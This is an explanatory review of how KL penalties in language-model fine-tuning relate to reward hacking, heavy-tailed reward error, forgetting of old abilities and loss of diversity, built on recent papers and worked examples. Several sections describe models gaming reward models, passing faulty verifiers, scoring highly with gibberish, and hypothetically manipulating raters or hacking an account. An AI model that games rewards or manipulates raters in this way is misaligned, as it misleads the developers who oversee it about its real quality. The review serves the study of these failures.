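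| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, some responses are ten trillion times as likely under the policy as under the reference, but they are still so rare that they add almost nothing to the KL, which is an average log-ratio. Their contribution to the KL grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, while their contribution to the mean reward grows with the reward itself.

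Large proxy gains at almost no KL are impossible when the error has a light tail. If the error is exponential with a mean of 1, raising its mean by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 11 − 1 − log 11, or 7.6 nats. A policy reaches this minimum by making the error exponential with a mean of 11. For a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase requires at least 50 nats.

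### From rewards to responses

Developers penalise the KL between two policies, which can be larger than the KL between their reward distributions, because a policy might produce the intended reward distribution and still change every answer. To rule this out, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of every response that scores above t by one factor, and the probability of every other response by another. Responses with the same reward then keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule the two KL values are equal.

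A language model can produce this distribution one token at a time by giving each next token the probability it has in that distribution, given the text so far. The argument relies on two features of RLHF: adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

A real model has a limited context length, so it can write only finitely many responses. Its reward is therefore bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. For practical purposes, Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to those values.

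### What happens to true utility

True utility barely changes in the proof. If utility is light-tailed, its average under any policy approaches the reference average as KL approaches zero. If its tails are as thin as those of a normal distribution, the square-root law implies that a policy 0.0003 nats from the reference can raise or lower average utility by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. A developer would see the proxy reward rise by 15 points while the average quality of the responses barely changed.

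"Catastrophic" therefore has a milder meaning here than in ordinary speech. A discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier forum post by the same authors, compares it with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses a skill completely but does not become much worse than random. Optimisation has achieved nothing, and the developer has been misled about the result. If utility is light-tailed, a KL this small does guarantee against loss of average utility.

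That condition matters because harm can be heavy-tailed too. If losses from bad responses follow the x⁻³ law, the table above applies with its signs reversed. A policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can then lower average utility by 15 points through one response in 1,000. Kwa was asked about heavy-tailed utility in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a May 2024 forum post that preceded the paper, and replied that KL puts essentially no restriction on the average of anything heavy-tailed.

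### When the penalty works

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches any given level of true utility once the coefficient β is small enough.

The exponential factor in the best penalised policy is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). When the true utility V and the reward error X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. If V is also normal with mean zero and variance σ_V², its average under the new policy is σ_V²/β, so halving β doubles the average true utility, however noisy the reward model is.

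The noise does affect KL, which in this case is (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(2β²). If utility has a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, the policy is 2 nats from the reference when the reward model is perfect, 4 nats when its error is as variable as utility, and 202 nats when the error has a standard deviation of 10. Average true utility rises by 2 in all three cases.

The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than the one it states. An exponential distribution is light-tailed under the definition above, but if the error is exponential with mean 1, no optimal policy exists when β ≤ 1. Raising the error's mean from 1 to m adds m − 1 to the reward and m − 1 − log m nats to the KL divergence. At β = 1 the net gain is log m, which grows without limit as m increases, and at smaller β it grows even faster. In general, no optimal policy exists when β is at or below the mean of the exponential error, so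 at β = 0.1 a mean error of 0.1 points is enough to rule one out. The result holds at every β only if the tails fall faster than any exponential.

Heavy-tailed reward error is also a problem without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold. Proxy reward is the sum of utility and error. If these are independent and the error has a much heavier tail, a very high proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error, so the selected responses have ordinary utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the threshold rises, average utility returns to its reference level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, and grows without limit if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential.

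They also simulated best-of-n with independent utility and error, taking n up to 65,536. Utility had twice the standard deviation of the error in most cases, so the proxy was fairly accurate on ordinary responses. With normal error, the utility of the selected response kept rising. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student-t error, which are heavy-tailed, utility rose at first, then began to decline at an n of around 100 or 1,000, which is a KL divergence of about 4 to 6 nats. With Lévy-distributed error, which is extremely heavy-tailed, utility never rose much above zero.

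This failure happens at a moderate KL, unlike the one in the main theorem. Best-of-n can make a one-in-a-trillion response a billion times more likely only if n is at least a billion.

### Error that depends on quality

Real reward models may well make larger errors on some kinds of response than on others, in which case the positive result no longer applies. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Utility is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error is normally distributed with standard deviation 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

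A very high proxy reward can now come from very high utility, or from middling utility and a large error. The second is far more likely because the error is more variable than utility. As the threshold rises, average utility approaches 1, since a large total is easiest to reach from the top of the noisy range. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but they are still right that average utility approaches a fixed level instead of growing without limit.

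Optimisation becomes harmful if the example is changed slightly, so that the noisy responses are those with utility between −2 and −1 and the others have no error. Under the best KL-penalised policies, average utility first rises from 0 to about 0.75 at roughly 1 nat. The policies then increasingly favour the noisy responses, and average utility falls to about −0.6 by 8 nats and ends near −1. This reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, without any heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence between error and utility explains that result, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

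Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a similar situation for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that a reward model's scores are normally distributed within each group, and that correct answers have the higher average but incorrect ones the larger spread. A small n then favours correct answers, while a very large n almost always selects an incorrect one. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

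n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000, or 7 nats. If the second standard deviation is 1.5, n* is only about 7, or 1.1 nats.

Dependence between the goal and the error is sometimes harmless. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if the two are jointly normal, with any correlation, selecting for an extreme proxy score keeps raising the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. In their second case, the goal is exponentially distributed and the error has a power-law tail that produces its largest values when the goal is near zero. Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal to zero, its lowest possible value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application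 to value alignment* (2024) shows that over-optimising the proxy does unlimited harm if the error's tail is thickest where the goal is infinitely bad.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Since nobody can observe the error directly, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked approximately normal. The tails of Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a much less realistic reference policy than a chat model. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, although two heavy tails could in principle cancel out.

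Later work with newer reward models supports this. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions from each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The middle of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. With such a tail, according to *Whether or Where?* (2026), raising the top score a by one more point requires multiplying the number of samples by roughly exp(a/σ²). If the standard deviation σ is 1, this is about 55 times as many samples at a score of 4 and about 150 times as many at a score of 5.

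Random samples reveal little about the responses that matter most for the theorem. A sample of 16,000 shows how the reward behaves down to about one response in 16,000, whereas the policy that gained 15 points for 0.02 nats relied on responses with a frequency of one in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used an automated search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's ordinary responses. But its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, so writing it 1% of the time would cost

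0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats

and raise the average reward by only 0.026. For the same KL, a policy could draw every response from the top 1 in 630,000.

This calculation gives a simple test of whether a single response is dangerous at low KL. Making the response more likely raises expected reward, per nat of KL, by roughly its reward advantage divided by its negative log-probability. A response as improbable as this one would need an advantage of about a million points to raise expected reward by 15 points at 0.02 nats, but the search found an advantage of 2.6.

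In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored at 34 to 44 on average, compared with 17 for GPT-5's answers. However, a policy that wrote a 44-point string instead of a 17-point answer 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about a quarter of a point. Scores this high would be a serious problem if the policy could move far from the reference, but they are much too low to produce the large gains at almost no KL that the main theorem describes.

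*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* expresses less confidence about future rewards and lists settings where heavy tails seem more likely: financial returns, physics simulator exploits that produce values thousands of times greater than normal, and ratings on an unbounded scale, where a model might manipulate the rater into writing down a huge number. An agent trained to maximise its expected wealth might do best with a policy that has a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account.

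### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem proves that bad policies exist near the reference, but training may never reach them. Reinforcement learning mostly reinforces responses that the model has already produced. A run that samples ten million responses has about one chance in 100,000 of producing a given one-in-a-trillion response, unless earlier updates have made that response more likely. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With heavy-tailed error and a fixed β, they think KL is more likely to grow without limit, along with reward, than to shrink to zero.

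They are more worried about training that holds KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β. The argument assumes that the policy can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severe each exploit is. Improving quality uses part of the KL budget. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, the policy gains more by using that part for exploits and letting quality slip back. This argument is informal, and it also assumes that training has already found the exploits.

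An experiment in the paper shows one way it could. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with PPO, treating a reward model's score as true utility and adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on the number of times "the" appeared in the response. Each additional "the" raised the proxy reward, so the policy could increase it step by step. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion.

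The KL target was 0.5 nats, but KL could exceed the target, and the paper does not report the KL the run reached. Filling most responses with one word would normally require far more than 0.5 nats. The experiment therefore shows that an adjustable penalty can fail when the reward error is heavy-tailed, but not that it failed at low KL. Kwa and colleagues add that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

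Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They note that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-n would choose the same ones. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a KL penalty and judged it with a stronger reward model.

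With the transformed scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With the original scores, there was no such clear separation. Heavy tails may not be the only reason. The transformation also enlarges high scores (the eighth power turns 2 into 256) while β stays at 1, which weakens the penalty relative to the largest rewards. The collapse came at the higher KL divergences, so a developer monitoring KL would have had some warning.

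A stronger KL penalty does not reliably prevent reward hacking either, even where nobody has altered the tails. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against the scores of a smaller judge model and evaluated the results with a larger one. Penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 led to similar reward hacking, as did training with no penalty. But the coefficient does not determine a run's final KL, so these results also do not show that hacking occurs close to the reference policy.

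Developers might also notice the problem before it spread. One commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* pointed out that training would have to sample a rare response for it to change the policy, and that a reward large enough to matter would be an obvious outlier. Kwa agreed that this was a fair criticism and revised the claim that such a policy could be "impossible" to tell from the reference, replacing the word with "difficult". He was still concerned about future training methods that optimise better or hide more of the process from people. With current methods, developers could guard against the problem by logging the largest individual rewards as well as the average KL.

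### Bounded rewards

The theorem does not apply to a reward with a fixed range, and Kwa and colleagues suggest limiting the range as one remedy. The limit has to be fairly low to help. If the power-law rewards in the table are capped at 100, no policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can raise their average by half a point, compared with 15 points without the cap. A cap at ten million would hardly change the result. Capping can also distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

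In RLVR the reward is usually 0 or 1, so its error cannot be heavy-tailed, but the automatic check can still be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls an incorrect response that passes the check a hack, and studies how hacks spread during training.

The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so the proportion of hacks among them stays as it was in the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives correct answers 10% of the time and hacks 1% of the time. As β approaches zero, the best policy makes both about nine times as common, giving correct answers 91% of the time and hacks 9% of the time. It reaches the maximum reward of 1 at a KL of 2.2 nats.

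Actual training can change the proportion of hacks among passing responses, because an update that affects one response also affects others. Moya and colleagues show that this proportion can grow if the changes that favour correct answers over failing ones also favour hacks over correct answers. A larger proportion of hacks then adds to the pressure towards hacking. Average reward can rise throughout while correctness falls.

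A KL penalty pulls the mix of correct answers and hacks back towards the reference policy's mix, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In experiments with a small model, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a setting where training without a strong penalty had pushed hacks below their original share. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

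No choice of β solves this in general. Moya and colleagues imagine two cases with the same model and the same automatic check, where the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other. The rewards, the training record and the KL are identical in both, so any rule based on them makes the same update. If that update reduces hacks in one case, it reduces correct answers in the other. To guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, a developer needs more information about which passing responses are correct. Moya and colleagues got this information by auditing some of those responses, and the resulting correction reversed the fall in correctness in their language-model experiment.

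## Forgetting: does KL on the new task predict lost abilities?

A model can earn its reward without reward hacking and still lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, even when the loss is partial. Whether KL tracks this loss depends largely on which prompts developers use to measure KL.

### Early regressions in InstructGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that people preferred its answers, but that PPO had lowered its scores on several public benchmarks despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02. The benchmarks included SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), and French-to-English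 translation.

The team tried two ways to recover the lost abilities. The first was to raise the KL coefficient, but even at 2.0, a hundred times the default, this did not fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. Penalising divergence from the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results. The second was to add ordinary pretraining text to the PPO updates, so that the model kept training on next-word prediction while it learned from the reward. In tests on a small model, one setting reversed the declines on SQuAD and DROP with little reduction in reward. The full method scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

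The KL penalty compares the policies on RLHF training prompts, while the other repair uses pretraining text, which covers much that those prompts leave out. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference on the prompts and still change on other text. But these experiments tested whether a penalty prevents forgetting, not whether KL predicts it.

### A proposed law of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on three new tasks in mathematics, chemistry and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in a simulator. On each task they compared SFT with RL. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT models imitated correct answers from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.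 The RL models received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

The team measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and in the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with a loss of old abilities, which was steepest when the new task was mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry questions.

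Retraining language models hundreds of times takes too much compute, so the team also built a small image task called ParityMNIST. The network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, every even digit is correct, so many policies are perfect at the task. The team first trained a three-layer network on ParityMNIST together with FashionMNIST, where the task is to classify pictures of clothing by type. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on FashionMNIST.

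RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Such labels can force a large change that the task does not require. Suppose that, when given an even digit, the network already spreads its probability evenly over the five even answers. All of those answers are correct, so RL has no errors to fix. If SFT moves 99% of the probability to 0 and splits the rest evenly among the other four, the forward KL is 3.2 nats and accuracy does not improve.

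The experiment produced about 500 models per method, including checkpoints saved during training. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate predictor and reported R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the fit accounts for.

| Difference between the original and the fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
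| Total variation (the largest change in the probability of any set of answers) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Models trained on the two sets of SFT labels forgot different amounts at the same accuracy, but their forgetting fell on the same curve when plotted against KL. Both directions of KL predicted forgetting far better than any measure of change in the network's weights or activations. The gap between the two directions is small, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer forward KL.

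Shenfeld and colleagues call this relationship an empirical forgetting law. It is remarkable because they measured KL on pictures of digits and forgetting on pictures of clothes. If it held generally, a developer could estimate the damage to a model's old abilities without listing those abilities or keeping data on them.

The oracle experiment tested whether KL contributes to forgetting or only accompanies it. For each picture, the team took the original network's probabilities, removed the wrong digits and rescaled the rest to add up to one. This gives the fully accurate distribution closest to the original in KL. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. In this task, the distribution the network learned mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

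In the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, but it may also be lower because KL predicts little of the forgetting within the RL group or within the SFT group. The RL models tended to have small KL and little forgetting, and the SFT models more of both, so a curve through the two groups could still have a high R².

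### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Since the RL runs had no KL penalty, something else must have kept their KL small. RL differs from SFT in two ways that might matter. It is on-policy, so the model learns from responses it has just written, and it usually lowers the probability of incorrect responses. To separate these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO learned from the model's own correct and incorrect responses, and a simpler RL method learned only from the model's own correct ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO, used a fixed set of correct and incorrect responses, and SFT used a fixed set of correct ones. The two on-policy methods behaved alike, reaching a given accuracy with much less KL and less forgetting than SFT and SimPO.

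The paper also gives a theoretical argument. Sampling from a policy and keeping only the correct answers produces the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original in reverse KL. With a reward of 0 or 1, each RL update moves the model towards this filtered version of itself. The paper proves that if the model matched the filtered version as closely as possible at every round, it would end at the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. The proof also requires a mathematically convenient family of policies, which the paper notes neural networks do not generally form.

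Ordinary gradient steps do not match the filtered version at every round, and this makes a difference even in a tiny model. One such model has an adjustable score for each of three answers, two correct ones with starting probabilities of 30% and 10% and a wrong one with 60%. The closest perfectly accurate policy keeps the correct answers in their original ratio of 3 to 1. Small steps along the exact gradient favour the likelier answer, and by the time accuracy reaches 99% the ratio is about 24 to 1. RL in this example therefore ends with a reverse KL of 1.02 nats, which is fairly near the minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy but does not reach it.

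### Between methods and within them

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop in score on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. RL again caused much less forgetting. Training Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge with SFT raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on the others by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the general knowledge score by 14.6 points with no average drop on the others.

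Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. That supports the view that on-policy data protects old abilities more than the penalty does. KL also predicted forgetting less well than in *RL's Razor*. Chen and colleagues measured forward KL on the new task for the two smallest models, in 18 combinations of model, task and method. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. Using the logarithm of KL, which keeps the very large Countdown values from dominating, raises the correlation to 0.62.

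The individual cases show where forward KL predicts forgetting. Each cell below gives the forward KL, then the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT on the model's own correct answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
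| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. KL values were also not comparable across tasks. Training Qwen with GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, while SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions produced a KL of only 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points.

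SFT on a model's own correct answers is the language-model counterpart of training on the oracle labels in ParityMNIST. The original model answers each prompt five times, and training uses only the correct answers. These are samples from the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original model, yet training on them caused heavy forgetting and, in most cases, a large KL.

The number of possible answers may explain the difference. ParityMNIST has only ten labels, so a modest sample represents the distribution well. Five written answers cover almost none of the answers a language model could generate, and training on them repeatedly can push the model towards those five. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task. Sampling fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data worked better, matching ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting.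 A developer therefore cannot infer a small KL from the choice of training data, and has to measure it on the trained model.

### Which abilities a model loses

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the law while teaching models new facts from documents. The documents were synthetic news articles that contradicted the models' existing knowledge (KUP) and biomedical texts (BioASQ). For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the paper compared the average KL per token on the training documents with the decline in instruction following and mathematics.

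With the news articles, all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. With the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55, so models with a larger KL tended to forget less. The exception was Llama's mathematics score, at +0.39. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that each correlation is based on only six models. At that sample size, a correlation must be about 0.81 or more in size to be statistically distinguishable from zero. None of these was that large, so the results don't reproduce the law but are too weak to refute it.

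In the same experiments, Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better guide to which abilities would suffer by comparing each model with its pretrained version, before any instruction tuning or RL. Fine-tuning most damaged the skills that had improved most since pretraining, with correlations of 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 27% on hard mathematics problems after pretraining and 50% after post-training. Fine-tuning on the news articles lowered its score to 24%.

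Some scores rose instead. The post-trained Qwen3-8B scored 47% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 57% for its pretrained version. Fine-tuning the post-trained model on the news articles raised its score to 54%. Fine-tuning seems to have partly returned the models to their pretrained behaviour, which removed some skills and restored others. KL does not distinguish between losing skills and restoring them.

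Adding a KL penalty to SFT had mixed results here. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 3B on the news articles lowered its mathematics score from 37% to 24% without the penalty, but only to 36% with it. However, the model also learned less from the articles with the penalty, answering 37% of the questions about them correctly instead of 45%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the mathematics score fell from 50% to 24% without the penalty and still fell to 28% with it.

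Padmanabhan and colleagues had more success with context distillation. A frozen copy of the original model is given the earlier part of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training must match those predictions without that text, so it has to learn the missing information. The training loss is a KL divergence, but it is measured from the copy that was given the text, so it does not penalise the changes needed to learn the facts. At the highest learning rate tested on Qwen 2.5 7B, this method reduced instruction following by 8.4 points, compared with 14.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned more from the articles.

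### New prompts and old prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the usual KL penalty uses the wrong prompts. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. RL caused forgetting in this setting. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% when tested on each task right after learning it and 48.5% on the same tasks after all five. With SFT, the average fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. With GRPO, the 2-billion-parameter model's navigation score dropped from 54.8% to 17.1%.

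Luo and colleagues also tried GRPO with a KL penalty on the prompts of the current task. It raised the larger model's final average to 52.2% but lowered the smaller model's from 44.3% to 42.3%. The average score straight after learning each task fell in both models, from 59.3% to 58.7% in the larger and from 55.9% to 48.8% in the smaller. Luo and colleagues misread *RL's Razor* as crediting the KL penalty for RL's resistance to forgetting, when Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a penalty. Although the penalty was unreliable, measuring KL on the new task may still be useful.

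The theoretical part of their argument is stronger. Let D be the average forward KL per token on prompts from the old task, with the old policy writing the text. If responses have up to H tokens and rewards span a range B, then

|old-task reward before − old-task reward after| ≤ B √(H D / 2)

The proof bounds the change in average reward by B times the total variation between the two policies. Pinsker's inequality then bounds total variation in terms of KL, and the chain rule expresses the KL of a whole response as H times the average KL per token. Every step uses prompts from the old task. KL on new prompts doesn't give this bound, because a model could answer all the new prompts exactly as before and still change its answer to every old prompt.

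The theorem shows where to measure KL, but its bound is too loose to be much use for responses of ordinary length. Suppose that the reward is accuracy, so B is 1, and that responses have 1,000 tokens. At only 0.001 nats per token, the total KL is 1 nat and the bound allows accuracy to fall by 71 percentage points. At 0.002 nats per token, it sets no limit. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 points, a developer would have to keep KL below 0.000005 nats per token, which is too small to be practical.

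Developers often no longer have the old prompts, so Luo and colleagues designed a method that doesn't need them. It identifies the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. The 4-billion-parameter model finished with an average of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best competing RL method. KL on the old tasks' prompts was also much lower, which fits the theory. But this compares only two training methods, so it is weak evidence of how closely forgetting follows KL on old prompts.

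Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, measured changes on both kinds of prompt across many more methods. They trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on seven other benchmarks. The methods were SFT, RLVR and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities at each token. Instead of KL they used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL of each distribution from the midpoint between them:

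JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p || m) + ½ KL(q || m), where m = (p + q)/2

JS is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with JS in nats per token and changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training method | JS on mathematics | JS on other tasks | Change in mathematics | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0770 | 0.0263 | +9.79 | −4.50 |
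| RLVR | 0.0406 | 0.0034 | +6.48 | +0.23 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 0.0061 | 0.0100 | −1.91 | −2.70 |
| Distillation from its own SFT version | 0.0708 | 0.0194 | +2.21 | −2.72 |
| Distillation from its own RLVR version | 0.0422 | 0.0047 | +6.17 | −0.24 |

RLVR changed the model's predictions on mathematics, the new task, nearly seven times as much as distillation from Qwen3-8B did. Yet the model's score on other tasks rose by 0.23 points after RLVR and fell by 2.70 after distillation. Predicting forgetting from the change in predictions on the new task would therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order, while using the change in predictions on other tasks ranks them correctly.

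Across a wider set of models, forgetting also correlates more strongly with JS on other tasks than with JS on mathematics. For all eight trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B in the paper, the correlation works out at 0.92 for other tasks and 0.44 for mathematics. For the ten versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures are 0.59 and −0.21.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the student learns from each teacher. Qwen3-8B has different habits from Qwen2.5-7B on every subject, so a student that imitates it on mathematics also picks up habits that affect other subjects. A teacher trained from the student's own base model with RLVR differs from the student mainly in how it does mathematics. To test this explanation, they taught Qwen3-4B with two versions of Qwen3-8B. The student's predictions changed 0.64 times as much on other tasks as on mathematics when the teacher was the base version,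 but only 0.14 times as much when the teacher had first been trained on mathematics with RLVR.

These results also complicate the explanation based on on-policy data. Every distilled student learned from its own responses, but Qwen3-8B lost 4.14 points on other tasks when the teacher was its SFT version and gained 0.75 when the teacher was its RLVR version. A model that learns from its own responses can still forget if the teacher rewards a broad change in style.

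The strong correlation for other tasks calls for some caution, because Xu and colleagues measured JS divergence on the same benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. A model whose predictions on a benchmark have not changed will get the same score, so part of the correlation is almost automatic. A developer who has such a benchmark can also run it instead of measuring divergence. Measuring divergence on old prompts is more useful for abilities that developers can prompt for but cannot score reliably, such as giving sensible advice.

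### When the law still holds

The ratio of the change on other tasks to the change on the new one helps explain why the law worked so well in ParityMNIST and so poorly elsewhere. If the ratio is constant, the change on old prompts can be predicted from the change on new ones. In ParityMNIST, every run had the same starting network, new task and old task, so the ratio was unlikely to vary much. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.08 for RLVR, 0.34 for SFT and 1.65 for distillation from Qwen3-8B, a twentyfold range.

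KL on the new task therefore remains a reasonable warning sign of forgetting when a developer compares RL with SFT on one task, starting from one model. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both found a large gap between those two methods. The evidence does not support using KL to choose between two kinds of SFT, to compare training on different tasks or to judge distillation from an unrelated teacher. For those purposes, a developer needs prompts that exercise the abilities worth keeping, even if the prompts have no scoring rule.

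## Diversity: how little KL it takes to narrow a model's answers

Diversity is the variety in a model's responses to the same prompt. A model can lose diversity and still solve every problem it used to solve, if it keeps only one way of solving each. Diversity matters to someone who asks for ten story ideas and wants ten different ones, or to a search that samples thousands of candidate molecules and gains nothing from duplicates. When a model concentrates on one or a few kinds of answer, or modes, researchers call it mode collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence, going back to work on RLHF by Kirk and colleagues in 2023, that RL improves quality but reduces diversity.

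### Measuring diversity

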